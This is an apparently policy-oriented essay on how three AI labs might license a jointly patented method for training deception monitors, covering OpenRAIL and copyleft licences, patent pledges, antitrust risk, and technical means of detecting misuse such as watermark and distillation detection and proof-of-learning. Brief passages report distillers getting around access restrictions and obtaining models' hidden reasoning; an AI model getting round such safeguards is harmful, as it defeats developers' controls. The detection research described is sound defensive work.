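The best-known version, OpenRAIL, lets people use, change and share a model for any purpose not on a list of forbidden uses, as long as they impose the same restrictions on anyone they share it with. BigScience, an international research project, used it in 2022 for its language model BLOOM. Research-only versions come closer to a field-of-use restriction.

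| Licence | Free of charge? | Open to everyone? | Free of use limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| W3C patent licence | Yes | Yes | No, the owner may limit it to the standard |
| Apache 2.0 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPLv3 | Yes, though people may sell copies | Yes | Yes, but distributors must pass on the same freedoms |
| OpenRAIL | Yes | Yes | No, it forbids listed harms |
| Llama 2 | Yes, for most users | No, companies with over 700 million monthly users need separate permission | No, it forbids listed harms |
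| Three-lab safety-only licence | Yes | No | No |

*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) compares 77 clauses from seven of these licences and sorts them into 22 kinds. Almost all the licences had rules on discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law. Some also covered medical advice, weapons or malware. None of the 22 kinds of clause would stop lab B from building a better coding assistant. The labs could borrow wording from these licences to forbid a particular harm, but would find little to help them confine a method to good uses.

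Mitchell (2023), a lawyer, questioned in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* how much of the purpose of one version of the RAIL licences was to express ethical concern and how much was to pursue abusers. Muñoz Ferrandis (2023), a member of the RAIL initiative, saw the licences as a way to establish community norms, so expressing concern would be part of the point. That is a fair answer for a university group that wants to discourage misuse, but it is less help to lab A, whose rivals have a strong financial reason to ignore a norm.

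The Free Software Foundation rejects licences that restrict harmful uses, and in April 2026 it called them unethical, according to Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses are "Unethical and Nonfree"*. It argued that they restrict users without giving them the training data, settings and source code they would need to control the software. A safety researcher at a small university might sympathise, because it is hard to check a monitor without knowing how it was trained.

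### How common are these licences?

McDuff and colleagues' 2024 study counted licences on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. In September 2022, 209 model repositories used a RAIL licence, about 1% of those with any licence. By January 2024, 41,700 did, or 24%, and only Apache was more common.

The count probably overstates how many developers deliberately chose a RAIL licence. The image generator Stable Diffusion used one, and people who adapted it had to keep the restrictions, so one developer's decision spread to many repositories. RAIL licences ranked fourth by downloads. The researchers also interviewed developers about their reasons, but only four, all of whom had adopted such a licence.

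McDuff and colleagues (2025) repeated the count with 1.7 million repositories, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. This time 12.1% used behavioural-use licences and 61.5% used open-source ones. If the percentages refer to repositories with a licence, about 79,000 had behavioural restrictions. McDuff and colleagues emphasise that this number had grown since 2024, but the share had halved. The two studies may have grouped licences slightly differently, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

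The 2025 study also looked at an online tool that helps developers write their own behavioural-use licences. Between March 2024 and May 2025, people used it to create 308 licences, not counting obvious tests. The tool offered 25 clauses, ten of them compulsory. Half of the users customised the rest. They chose the most restrictions for models and the fewest for source code, which more closely resembles a training method.

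These figures show that some developers want to restrict how people use their work. They are weaker evidence that developers agree on which restrictions to use, because every licence had to contain the same ten clauses. The figures also don't show whether anyone released a model under a given licence, or whether users obeyed it.

### What developers use for models and safety tools

The 2025 count stopped in May of that year, so individual releases are a better guide to recent practice. Several large developers have dropped their use limits. The Chinese company DeepSeek put behavioural restrictions on its V3 model but released R1 under the permissive MIT licence in January 2025. OpenAI chose Apache 2.0 for its gpt-oss models that August. Google prohibited certain uses of its earlier Gemma models but switched to Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4 in April 2026. Mistral, IBM and Alibaba had already released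 prominent models under open-source licences.

Exceptions include Meta, which kept a use policy for its Llama models, and Stable Diffusion's developers, who moved to an open-source licence and then back to a restricted one. McDuff and colleagues suggest that developers hesitate to use these clauses partly because nobody has standardised them or tested them in court. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to the most capable American models, so they have much less need for a licence that applies to anyone who receives the weights.

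Developers also often release safety tools without use limits. The UK AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, its software for testing models, under the MIT licence. Anthropic did the same in October 2025 with Petri, which uses AI agents to look for bad behaviour in other models. That month OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard under Apache 2.0. This classifier applies any written policy its user supplies, whether or not the policy concerns safety. Meta's Llama Guard, which also screens text, comes with Llama's restrictions. These forbid harmful uses but do not require a safety purpose.

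All these tools test or monitor a model from outside. They are useful to a competitor, but much less useful than a training method that improves the competitor's main product, so their licences are only limited evidence of how labs would license something like RLHF.

Lawmakers could bring licence conditions back. In mid-2026 California's legislature was considering SB 1000, which would require some generative AI providers to make licensees keep their systems compliant with the state's transparency rules. A provider that learned a licensee had modified a system so that it no longer complied would have 72 hours to end the licence. GitHub and other companies objected that open-source licences are irrevocable.

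Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, replied that the companies had not named a single affected model. He argued that permissive licences let a distributor add terms, and that the GPL already requires anyone who cannot obey both the licence and another legal duty to stop distributing the program. The GPL point is less reassuring than he suggests, because the program would then be unavailable. Still, the bill shows that a government can require a licence condition that developers would not choose.

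### Copyleft with a trusted enforcer

Enforcing a behavioural-use licence depends on the owner of the licensed work being willing to sue, and most developers have neither the money nor the inclination. In *Leveraging IP for AI governance* (2023), Schmit, Doerr and Wagner proposed a remedy called Copyleft AI with Trusted Enforcement. Developers would release their work under ethical terms that everyone who built on it had to pass on, just as the GPL requires people to pass on its freedoms. They would then assign their enforcement rights to a trusted organisation, which would act somewhat like a regulator.

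Suppose the labs release their training code this way. Company D modifies it and gives the new version to Company E, which uses it for a forbidden purpose. The labs might never have heard of E, but E received the code under the original terms. The organisation could investigate E, demand that it stop, or sue. It could also be more lenient with companies that report their own violations, which might reveal breaches that outsiders could not detect.

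The idea addresses a real weakness, because one body enforcing thousands of licences could afford lawyers and technical staff. But American courts do not let copyright owners transfer only the right to sue for infringement. In *Righthaven v. Hoehn* (2013), a newspaper's owner had assigned copyrights to a company so that it could sue people who reposted articles. A federal appeals court threw out the company's cases because the newspaper's owner had kept real control of the copyrights. Each lab would have to transfer actual ownership, or at least an exclusive right, and some would be reluctant.

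A bigger problem for a training method is that copyleft applies to copies and adaptations of the code. E's office assistant is a set of weights that the code helped to produce, and the weights may contain none of the code. A court could easily decide that the terms covered only the training program. People already disagree about how far copyleft reaches. TagTeam's *FSF Requests Anthropic to Release AI Models Under Free License* (2026) summarises the Free Software Foundation's concern that Anthropic had trained on a book under a share-alike licence, and its request that the company free the resulting models. The request does not settle the legal question. The labs could write a condition that expressly covered trained models, but it would depend more on contract law or the patent than on copyleft.

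Finding an enforcer that everyone trusts is also hard. An organisation funded by penalties would have a reason to find violations, while one funded by donations from labs would have a reason to overlook them. The enforcer could also sell exemptions. According to LWN, the open-source lawyer Richard Fontana told an audience that the GPL had unintentionally created a "control point" of this kind, because a copyright owner can offer paying customers a different licence. Lab C would want a veto if the enforcer could sell D permission to train office assistants.

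The Free Software Foundation also wants developers to entrust copyrights to organisations that can afford to enforce copyleft, but only to protect users' freedom. Because the two sides disagree about what a licence should say, developers could not combine the labs' ethical-copyleft code with GPL code and distribute the result.

### Less exclusion, less confinement

Offering the method to everyone on equal terms would remove one antitrust worry, because D could no longer complain that three larger rivals had kept a useful safety technology for themselves. Regulators would probably also take the labs' claim to be working for safety more seriously.

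A free licence would not answer the customers' complaint if it still excluded office assistants. Labs A, B and C have 70% of that market. If companies with another 25% accepted the same licence, suppliers of 95% of office assistants would have agreed to leave the method out of them. The labs could fairly reply that the patent already stopped those companies from using the method without permission, so the licence had not taken away anything they could do before. But customers would still have no better assistant to buy, and the labs would still have to defend the limit they had agreed among themselves.

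Releasing the method under Apache 2.0 would largely answer both complaints, as long as the labs had no side agreement about their products. But the labs could no longer limit the method to safety uses. Lab B could use the released code in its coding assistant the next day. Lab A would lose its lead, and lab C would have helped to speed up the whole industry.

Openly licensing a method that also improves commercial performance might still be worthwhile if the method makes models much safer, since companies would have a commercial reason to adopt it. An extra 5% of commercial performance may be acceptable if it helps get a large reduction in deception into every major model. If the safety gain is small and the commercial gain is large, the labs should be much more reluctant to release the code, particularly because they cannot take it back.

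The labs can choose different licences for different parts of their work. Monitors, test prompts and evaluation software do more good when outsiders can inspect and improve them, and the labs would give up relatively little by making them open source. They could keep the training method under a signed contract, where a field-of-use restriction is more likely to hold up.

The labs could also delay an open-source release. Some software companies use the Business Source License, which restricts commercial use at first but converts to an open-source licence within four years. The labs could choose 18 months for their training code, and outsiders would know from the start when they could use it freely.

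## Patent pledges

A patent pledge is a company's public promise not to sue people who use its invention. The company keeps the patent and can still enforce it against anyone the promise does not cover. For example, Monsanto promised not to sue farmers whose fields accidentally contained traces of its patented crops, but it sued the soybean farmer in *Bowman*, who had grown new generations on purpose. *Patent Pledges* (Contreras, 2015) describes a database of more than 150 pledges made outside standards organisations.

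If the three labs pledged not to sue anyone who used their method for safety, company D could train a deception monitor without signing anything. How far D could rely on the pledge would depend on what kind of promise it was.

### What a pledge is in law

The clearest kind of pledge is a public licence, in which the owner publishes full terms and grants permission to everyone who accepts them. Many pledges are less formal announcements. A court might treat one as a contract that people accept by doing what it describes, as someone accepts a reward offer by returning a lost watch. Under the doctrine of promissory estoppel, it might also hold the owner to the promise because somebody relied on it, for instance by building a factory, and would suffer if the owner broke it.

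Neither contract nor reliance theory fits a statement on a website very well. Contreras (2013), in *Patent Pledges Outside Standards-Setting Organizations*, pointed out that such a statement lacks the usual features of a contract, such as acceptance and something given in return. A company that claims reliance must show that it relied on that particular promise.

Both problems arose in a dispute over COVID-19 vaccines. In October 2020 Moderna announced that "while the pandemic continues" it would not enforce its COVID-19 patents against companies making vaccines to fight it. In March 2022 it limited the promise to vaccines for 92 low- and middle-income countries and said that other manufacturers needed a licence. It later sued Pfizer and BioNTech, which argued that the original promise protected them until May 2023, when the World Health Organization ended the global emergency.

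In *Pfizer Inc & Anor v Modernatx Inc* (2024), the English High Court held that Moderna's announcement had given Pfizer and BioNTech permission, but that Moderna could withdraw this permission and had done so in March 2022. The court found no contract, partly because the two companies were already making vaccines and had signed supply agreements before the announcement. They also admitted that they had not relied on the promise.

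Moderna's announcement ended with a warning to investors that its forward-looking statements were neither promises nor guarantees. The judge read this as reserving Moderna's right to change its mind. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Moderna's U.K. Vaccine Patent Pledge Cut Short by Boilerplate* (2024) notes that American public companies routinely add such language to press releases, so other pledges may have the same weakness.

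The judge heard expert evidence on American law, but the ruling does not bind American courts. Crowell & Moring's *USPTO Finds Claims of Two of Moderna’s mRNA Patents Unpatentable* observed that a federal court in Massachusetts might still have to decide whether the announcement gave an implied licence.

Company D would be in a better position than Pfizer if it started building its monitor after reading the labs' pledge and recorded its reasons for doing so. A company that was already building a monitor might have only a permission that the labs could withdraw.

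Contreras would decide which pledges to enforce by asking what the owner wanted other people to do. A pledge should bind an owner that wanted companies to invest in a technology, but usually not one that mainly wanted good publicity. The labs would probably want both, but there is a good case for enforcing a pledge meant to get outsiders to adopt their method. Contreras has also proposed that companies should not have to prove specific reliance in industries where pledges are common and well understood. That would help D less, because pledges seem to be rare in AI.

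### Terms, withdrawal and later owners

A pledge should identify the patents it covers, who benefits, which uses it allows, any conditions, and when it ends. Three well-known pledges differ on these points.

| | Eco-Patent Commons (2008) | Open COVID Pledge, first licence (2020) | Tesla (2014, with later terms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 248 patents from 13 companies | All patents and copyrights the pledger could license | All Tesla's present and future patents, except jointly owned ones and some it acquires |
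| Who benefits | Anyone | Anyone who accepts the licence | Anyone acting in "good faith" |
| Permitted use | Products and processes with an environmental benefit | Ending the pandemic and reducing its effects | Electric vehicles and related equipment |
| Main condition | Owner may enforce against users who bring certain patent claims against it | Owner may suspend the licence of a user who sues it | User must not assert intellectual property against Tesla, challenge its patents or sell imitations |
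| Duration | Irrevocable | Until a year after the WHO declares the pandemic over | Irrevocable, according to Tesla |

Tesla's pledge excludes jointly owned patents. If lab A had made a similar pledge about its own patents, that pledge would not cover the joint method.

Even an irrevocable pledge is of little use if nobody can find it. Hitachi joined the Eco-Patent Commons in 2011 with a patent on recycling parts. By mid-2012 the scheme's list no longer included the company, and Contreras could not identify the patent, although the pledge still applied under the rules. Contreras suggested a public register, perhaps run by patent offices. The labs could at least list their patents by number and deposit a dated copy of the pledge with a third party.

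The owner may also sell the patent. One company had promised to license a computer-networking patent to anyone using a particular standard for a flat $1,000. A later owner, N-Data, said it would not honour the promise. The FTC accused N-Data of unfair competition in 2008, and N-Data settled by agreeing to keep to the original terms. In 2011 the bankrupt telecommunications company Nortel proposed to sell about 4,000 patents free of earlier commitments. Manufacturers objected, and the buyers agreed to honour Nortel's licensing promises. Because both disputes ended in agreement, neither established whether such promises legally bind a later owner.

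Mondaq's *Tesla's patent pledge* contrasts Tesla's original announcement, which did not cover a sale of the patents, with a Google open-source software pledge, which requires later owners of the patents to honour it. The labs should copy Google's approach, especially if one of them might go bankrupt.

### Limits on purpose and on conduct

The Open COVID Pledge's *OCL-PC v1.0* licence allowed anyone to use the pledged patents "for the sole purpose of ending" the pandemic and minimising the disease's impact, including by diagnosing, preventing and treating it. A company could use a patented sensor in a COVID-19 test but not in a fitness watch, unless the watch also helped to control the disease.

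The limit still allowed commercial use. According to Open COVID Pledge's *About the Licenses*, the organisers would list licences with a narrower field, such as one that covered medical and research uses and excluded home entertainment, but not licences that banned commercial use. The labs could likewise let D sell its monitors at a profit.

The licence's end date was also easier to check than Moderna's, because it depended on a WHO declaration. Moderna's promise applied "while the pandemic continues", and the judge in Moderna's case found that this wording gave manufacturers no clear way to work out when their permission ended. The WHO ended the emergency in 2023, but that is not quite the same as declaring the pandemic over.

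Tesla instead limited the user's conduct. Musk (2014) wrote that the company would not "initiate patent lawsuits against anyone who, in good faith, wants to use our technology". Tesla later defined good faith by the conditions in the table. As quoted by Mondaq, those conditions also exclude a company that helps someone else challenge a Tesla patent or has a financial stake in the challenge.

Under these conditions, a car maker that used one Tesla battery patent would lose its protection if it sued Tesla over an unrelated invention of its own. Apache 2.0 is much milder, because a user loses its patent licence only if it claims that the licensed code infringes a patent. Murgitroyd's *Electric vehicle patent pledges* adds that Tesla's terms state that the pledge is not a licence, waiver or covenant not to sue, and that the definition of good faith leaves room for Tesla's own interpretation.

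In 2023 Tesla sued Cap-XX, an Australian maker of energy-storage devices, for patent infringement. It argued that Cap-XX had breached the pledge's good-faith condition in 2019 by suing Maxwell Technologies, which Tesla had just bought. On Tesla's reading, a user can lose protection because of a dispute with a company that Tesla acquires.

Later research found that Tesla's pledge encouraged inventions that built more directly on the company's technology, but did not meaningfully increase how many new inventions from other companies drew on it. One possible reason is uncertainty about what counted as "good faith".

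### Did the Eco-Patent Commons spread green technology?

IBM, Nokia, Pitney Bowes and Sony launched the Eco-Patent Commons in January 2008. Companies paid no fee to join but had to pledge at least one patent with environmental uses. IBM pledged a patent on recyclable packaging for electronic parts, and Nokia pledged one on turning old mobile phones into calculators.

Hall and Helmers (2013), in *Innovation and diffusion of clean/green technology*, studied 238 of the pledged patents, which covered 90 inventions. They compared these with other patents in the same technologies and with the same companies' other patents. To measure diffusion, they counted citations in later patents, since inventors who build on an earlier invention often cite it. Free access produced no significant increase in citations. The pledged patents were about as valuable as the average patent in their owners' portfolios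 but less valuable than others in the same technology.

The companies had pledged most of the patents in late 2008, and the citation data ended in early 2012, so the study might have missed a slow effect. Contreras joined Hall and Helmers for a second study with data up to 2017. They compared the pledged patents with patents of similar age and technology from the same patent offices. Pledged inventions had about 15 citations on average, compared with 29 for the comparison group. When they modelled how citations rise and fall with a patent's age, the pledged patents received about 25% fewer citations, and this gap did not change after the companies pledged them.

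The researchers also questioned inventors who had cited one of the patents after its owner pledged it. Only ten answered, all of them employees of companies in the scheme. Five knew about the citation, but none knew that the patent was free to use.

Citations miss companies that used an invention without patenting anything themselves. The scheme did not require users to register, so nobody could count them. The studies are fairly good evidence that the pledges did not lead to more patented inventions, but weaker evidence about whether they increased ordinary use.

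The lack of records also helped to end the scheme. Companies could not show their managers that anyone was benefiting, and some reduced their environmental programmes after the 2008 financial crisis. The website listed patents by owner rather than by the problem they solved, and the companies offered little technical help. The companies had hoped to benefit poorer countries, but they held none of the patents in low-income ones, so businesses there were already free to use the inventions. The organisers closed the scheme in 2016. More than a year later, at least three of the company representatives the researchers interviewed had not heard that it had closed.

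The labs' method would probably attract more interest than Nokia's calculators. But D would still need code, training data and advice on which settings work. If the labs pledged the patent and kept all of that secret, the pledge might bring them publicity without improving safety much.

### What AI developers have promised

By August 2024 OpenAI had nine granted US patents, some of them granted only nine or ten months after filing. The IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024) suggested that the company might be hurrying because it planned to enforce its patents or use them in licensing negotiations. Two months later, OpenAI announced a patent pledge.

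In *Our approach to patents* (2025), OpenAI pledges "to only use our patents defensively". The pledge applies as long as a party does not threaten or bring a claim against OpenAI, help someone else do so, or "engage in activities that harm us or our users".

The last exception could cover a rival that wins OpenAI's customers with a cheaper chatbot, since that harms the company in the ordinary sense of the word. Arguably, it could also cover a safety researcher who publishes a way around OpenAI's safeguards. A court might read "harm" more narrowly, but the statement does not define it. MBHB's *OpenAI’s patent licensing “promise” is not what it seems* (2024) argues that the exceptions are so broad that the statement is less of a promise than it seems. The statement also does not list the patents, define "defensively", or address withdrawal or a sale.

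Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI's Recent Patent Pledge* reports Ghosh's view that the pledge's legal force is unclear and that OpenAI can still enforce copyright, trade secrets and contracts. A rival that trained on ChatGPT's answers could therefore face a claim under OpenAI's terms of service even if OpenAI kept the pledge.

OpenAI mentions safety as one of its principles, but the pledge is not limited to safety methods or safety uses. If OpenAI patented a way to make models more honest, the pledge would let a rival use it to improve an office assistant, provided none of the exceptions applied. This is the commercial use that the three labs want to prevent.

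No leading developer appears to have made a pledge specifically about safety methods. Anthropic would have little to pledge at present, at least among its published patents. PatentVest, a patent-analytics firm, counts about 17 groups of related patents, nearly all bought from other companies. It says the one Anthropic filed itself covers an agent that operates a computer. PatentVest also thinks the leading labs patent their products more than the science behind them. That may change, since Google DeepMind's application in *Desjardins* concerned a training method.

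### A safety-only pledge from the three labs

The labs might publish this promise:

> We will not enforce the Method Patent against anyone for using the Method to train models that only monitor other AI systems for deception.

D could then train monitors freely. If it used the method to train an office assistant, the labs could sue it, as they could before the pledge. The labs would have spread the safety use while keeping their patent rights over commercial uses.

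A pledge would give the labs less than a signed licence, because D would not have promised them anything. D would not have to keep records, admit an auditor or share its improvements. If a court held the patent invalid, D could use the published method for any purpose, whereas a contractual promise might still bind it.

The labs could put more pressure on D by slightly rewording the pledge, so that they promise not to sue "anyone who uses the Method only to train monitors". After one forbidden training run, D would then lose its protection for all its monitors and could also be sued over the assistant. That might deter D, but it might also discourage a cautious company from using the method at all, particularly if the boundary between permitted and forbidden uses was unclear.

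Neither version would stop lab B from training its own office assistant with the method, because an owner who makes a pledge only gives up part of its right to stop others. Any limit on B has to come from a contract between co-owners or a licence from a separate owner.

A carelessly worded pledge could release a licensee from its field-of-use restriction. Suppose B's licence covers only monitors, but the owner also pledges not to sue "anyone who uses the Method for safety purposes". If B uses the Method to train its office assistant to be more honest and the owner sues, B can argue that "anyone" includes B and that honesty is a safety purpose. The pledge should therefore state that it does not widen any signed licence.

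The labs could make a separate public promise to keep the method out of their own assistants. Contreras notes that the FTC enforces companies' promises about personal data, but that courts and regulators seldom treat general statements of good intentions as binding. A customer would find it hard to show that it relied on B's promise not to improve its assistant with the method. If the labs made the promise together, it could also be the kind of agreement between competitors that antitrust law restricts.

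The pledge's antitrust risk would be greatest if the labs used the method in their own assistants while threatening outsiders who did the same. The labs have 70% of the assistant market, so a pledge described as a safety measure would help protect their sales. A single patent owner can usually choose whom to sue, but three competitors who choose together are deciding which of their rivals may use a technology. Suing D for selling a cheaper assistant while ignoring a company that bought computing from lab A would look particularly bad.

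The labs would have a partial defence. In *Professional Real Estate Investors v. Columbia Pictures* (1993), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law does not punish a lawsuit unless it is objectively baseless. But that rule protects a genuine patent suit more clearly than a private agreement about who may have a licence. The labs would be safer if an independent owner made enforcement decisions under published criteria and offered commercial licences to everyone on the same terms. However, lab C would not want the owner to sell those licences.

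A pledge can also ease antitrust concerns. In 2012 Apple, Microsoft and Google each assured the Justice Department that they would not seek court orders to block products that used certain wireless standards. The department cited those assurances when it approved several large patent deals. The labs could similarly promise regulators that D would always be able to build monitors.

The labs would have to intend to keep their pledge. In *Broadcom v. Qualcomm* (2007), a federal appeals court held that a deliberately false promise to license patents essential to a technical standard can harm competition. If the labs encouraged everyone to adopt their monitoring method while planning to withdraw the pledge later, D could make a similar argument. The labs could greatly reduce that risk by making the pledge irrevocable for anyone who starts using the method before the labs withdraw the pledge.

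## Detecting and proving out-of-field use in machine learning

How well a field-of-use limit works depends on how likely the labs are to catch a breach. Suppose labs A, B and C license their joint method for training deception monitors but not assistants. Lab B then releases a coding assistant that is much better than its predecessor at admitting when it has not run a test or cannot find a file. The joint method improves exactly this behaviour, so lab A suspects a breach, but it still has to prove that lab B used the method to train the assistant.

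### What lab A can see from outside

A can test B's assistant as a customer and read B's papers, job advertisements and conference talks, but these will not normally reveal how B trained the model. B could have used the joint method to make its assistant more honest, but it could also have rewarded answers that a computer can check, trained the model to imitate good examples, or copied another company's model. Later training also changes the weights, and the finished model contains no record of the steps that produced it.

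Some rough arithmetic shows how little an improvement proves. Say A starts with a 20% suspicion that B used the method. It thinks an improvement like this would appear 80% of the time if B had used the method and 50% of the time if B had not, because every lab is working on honesty. The improvement should then raise A's suspicion to

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 29%.

An odd side effect of the method would be much better evidence that B had used it. If 80% of models trained with the method used a peculiar phrase, and only 2% of other models did, finding the phrase in B's model would raise the probability that B had used the method from about 20% to 91%. But B could train the phrase away, and a model trained without the method could pick it up from text on the internet.

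B can also say that it found the technique independently, which would defeat a trade secret claim but not a patent claim. Whether it would defeat a contract claim depends on whether the labs restricted the technique itself or only the information they received from the project. Independent discovery will be harder to believe if the researchers who worked on B's version also attended the joint meetings, but it may still be true, because B probably worked on honesty before the project began. To avoid some of this dispute, each lab could deposit a sealed, dated description of its existing research with a third party before sharing anything.

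### Tests for copied text

Most research on detecting how a rival trained its model concerns distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). One approach is to watermark the teacher's text. The teacher's developer uses a secret key to add a faint pattern to the choice of words, and a student trained on enough of this text picks up traces of the pattern.

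Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, describe a detector that needs only the suspect's answers. They pass those answers through a small model of their own and calculate how it would have to change to make such answers more likely. They do the same with the teacher's watermarked text, and remove the changes that ordinary, unmarked models have in common. If the suspect trained on the watermarked text, what remains should match the real key better than it matches decoy keys the teacher never used. With M decoys, the probability of so good a match by chance is

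p = (1 + number of decoys that match at least as well) / (M + 1).

If the real key beats all 999 decoys, p is 0.001.

The researchers tested 1,200 student models that had trained on one teacher model's solutions to mathematics problems. They set the test to wrongly flag no more than about one in 1,000 models that had not trained on those solutions. It detected 79% of the students when the watermark used the shortest window of text and 45% when the window was three times as long. The best earlier detector found 29% and 1.3%, respectively. The new test still worked after a student was compressed or given further reinforcement learning, but further training on unwatermarked text could weaken it.

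A watermark helps only if the teacher's developer added one. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the suspect model with an earlier version of the same model, measuring how well each predicts a possible teacher's answers. If the later version has improved much more on one teacher's answers than on anyone else's, the suspect model was probably trained on that teacher's answers.

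In controlled experiments, this method identified the right teacher for all 19 students when the researchers specified that the teacher was among the candidates. Detecting whether distillation had happened at all was harder, and the test did so for only 13 of the 19. When the researchers removed the real teacher from the list, the test never identified another model as the teacher if they had calibrated it on other students of the same teacher. Without that calibration, it identified the wrong model in five of 19 cases.

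On models from outside the laboratory, the test detected six of seven known to have been trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, with no false positives. But the researchers could not identify the teacher model from R1's final answers alone, without its written reasoning, and many commercial developers hide their models' reasoning. The test also needs the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to words, which lab B need not give its customers.

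Two smaller studies had similar results. *Poster* (2026), a preliminary study, compares a suspect model with two groups of specially trained models, one distilled from the teacher and one not. The method separated distilled suspects from the others perfectly until some suspects were trained on paraphrased text, which put them between the two groups. Retraining the distilled group on paraphrases solved the problem, but a real investigator would have to guess how the suspect's training data had been disguised. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) tries to identify which examples were in a student's training data. On one dataset, its method ranked a real training example above an unused one 85.5% of the time. Older methods did so 43% to 48% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

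These tests could help lab A if B had trained its assistant on conversations written by one of the labs' models, especially if the labs had watermarked the conversations. They would not help if B had used the joint method with its own data. They might even miss reuse of the shared reward model, because a reward model supplies scores, not text to imitate.

### Copied weights and training records

Model fingerprints identify copied weights. A developer can plant one by training a model to give a strange answer to a secret question, or look for statistical similarities between two sets of weights. In July 2025 an anonymous group used such similarities to accuse Huawei of building one of its Pangu models from Alibaba's Qwen, which Huawei denied. A fingerprint might show that B had started its assistant from a shared model, but not that B had used a shared reward model for scoring, because the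 assistant would contain none of the reward model's weights.

An investigator can usually identify a method only by looking at how the developer ran the training. McDuff and colleagues note that automated scans can find licensed code but are worse at establishing how someone used it. A scan of B's files might find the joint training code attached to the coding assistant, which would be strong evidence. The scan would probably miss a version B had rewritten from scratch.

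A more thorough check is to repeat part of the training, as Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The developer saves copies of the model during training, together with the data and settings for each stage. An outsider loads one saved copy, repeats the next few steps, and checks that the result is close to the next copy. Computer chips introduce small differences, so the check cannot require an exact match. Other researchers later showed that a dishonest developer could exploit this tolerance to forge records with less computation than real training requires.

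B could also hand over genuine records of the wrong training run. The investigator therefore needs to confirm that the last saved copy from that run is the model B's customers use, and to check the computing bills for runs that B left out.

| Evidence | What it can identify | Would it expose B's use of the method? |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Training on marked text | Only if B reused the labs' marked text |
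| Comparison with an earlier model | Training on a known model's answers | Only if B copied those answers |
| Fingerprint | Copied weights | Only if B built its assistant from a shared model |
| Code scan | Shared code | Yes, if B ran that code and the investigator can see it |
| Repeating saved training steps | The procedure itself | Yes, if the records are complete and genuine |

### How developers have caught distillation

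AI companies have made specific accusations against their rivals. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers, and said that data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. It also detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

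By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses seven Chinese labs and attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. In an earlier letter to US lawmakers, described by Lawfare, Anthropic had counted 28.8 million exchanges from Alibaba in the six weeks to 5 June.

OpenAI has complained about distillation since early 2025. It told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. It made a similar accusation against Moonshot (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*) but did not offer hard evidence of Moonshot's involvement (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*). China's Ministry of Commerce has rejected the American allegations as lacking factual and legal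 grounds, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

Even if every accusation is correct, they give lab A little reason to expect that it could detect out-of-field use by lab B. Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, account details and patterns in the requests, not by examining their finished models. It had this evidence because the copying took place through its own service. Lab B, however, trains on its own computers and never has to send A a request.

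The labs could recreate some of that visibility by keeping a valuable part of the method, such as the reward model, on a server run by a neutral company. Each lab would send answers for scoring, and the server would log who sent what. In its February accusations, Anthropic said DeepSeek had used Claude in a similar way, as a reward model to grade answers. If B sent the server 200,000 programming answers, the neutral company would notice. But B could save enough scores to train its own imitation of the reward model, and then stop using the server.

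### What a court would require

If A sues in a US federal court, an improvement in B's assistant probably won't be enough to make A's complaint plausible, because every lab's assistant improves. The complaint might be plausible if A can also cite a talk in which one of B's engineers described an unusual step from the joint method. If the court finds the complaint plausible, A can demand B's training logs, code and emails, and question its engineers under oath. To win, A has to persuade the judge or jury that a breach is more likely than not.

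Sworn testimony can establish facts that technical tests such as watermarking struggle to prove. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) recounts that Elon Musk, testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI, acknowledged that his company xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models.

Proving out-of-field use does not guarantee a remedy. Sokhansanj argues that ordinary distillation fits poorly with copyright, patent and trade secret law, and that developers have a better case against the use of false accounts to get around a ban. In July he thought the trade secret argument would be different if distillers could obtain a model's hidden reasoning, but he saw no evidence that they could. Two months later, Anthropic reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had obtained it. The labs have a more direct claim against B, which signed a contract rather than accepting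 posted terms of the kind Henderson and Lemley doubt.

B may not have kept its logs. Courts can penalise a company that expects a lawsuit and destroys evidence, but the harshest penalties for lost electronic records require proof that the company meant to deprive the other side of them. The labs should therefore agree to keep complete training records for, say, three years. They could also let an arbitrator presume a breach if a lab's records are missing and its new model shows the improvements one would expect from the method.

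### People who leave with the method

Lab A might first hear of the breach from an engineer who has left B. But departing staff can also spread the method. A researcher on the joint project could move to company D, which has signed no agreement, and rebuild the method there in a few weeks.

In California, A cannot prevent this with a non-compete agreement. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids nearly all such agreements for employees, and since 2024 state law has also barred employers from trying to enforce those signed elsewhere. A can still require researchers to keep its secrets. But the federal trade secret statute does not let a judge bar someone from a job merely because of what they know, and California courts have refused to assume that a person in a similar job will inevitably disclose secrets.

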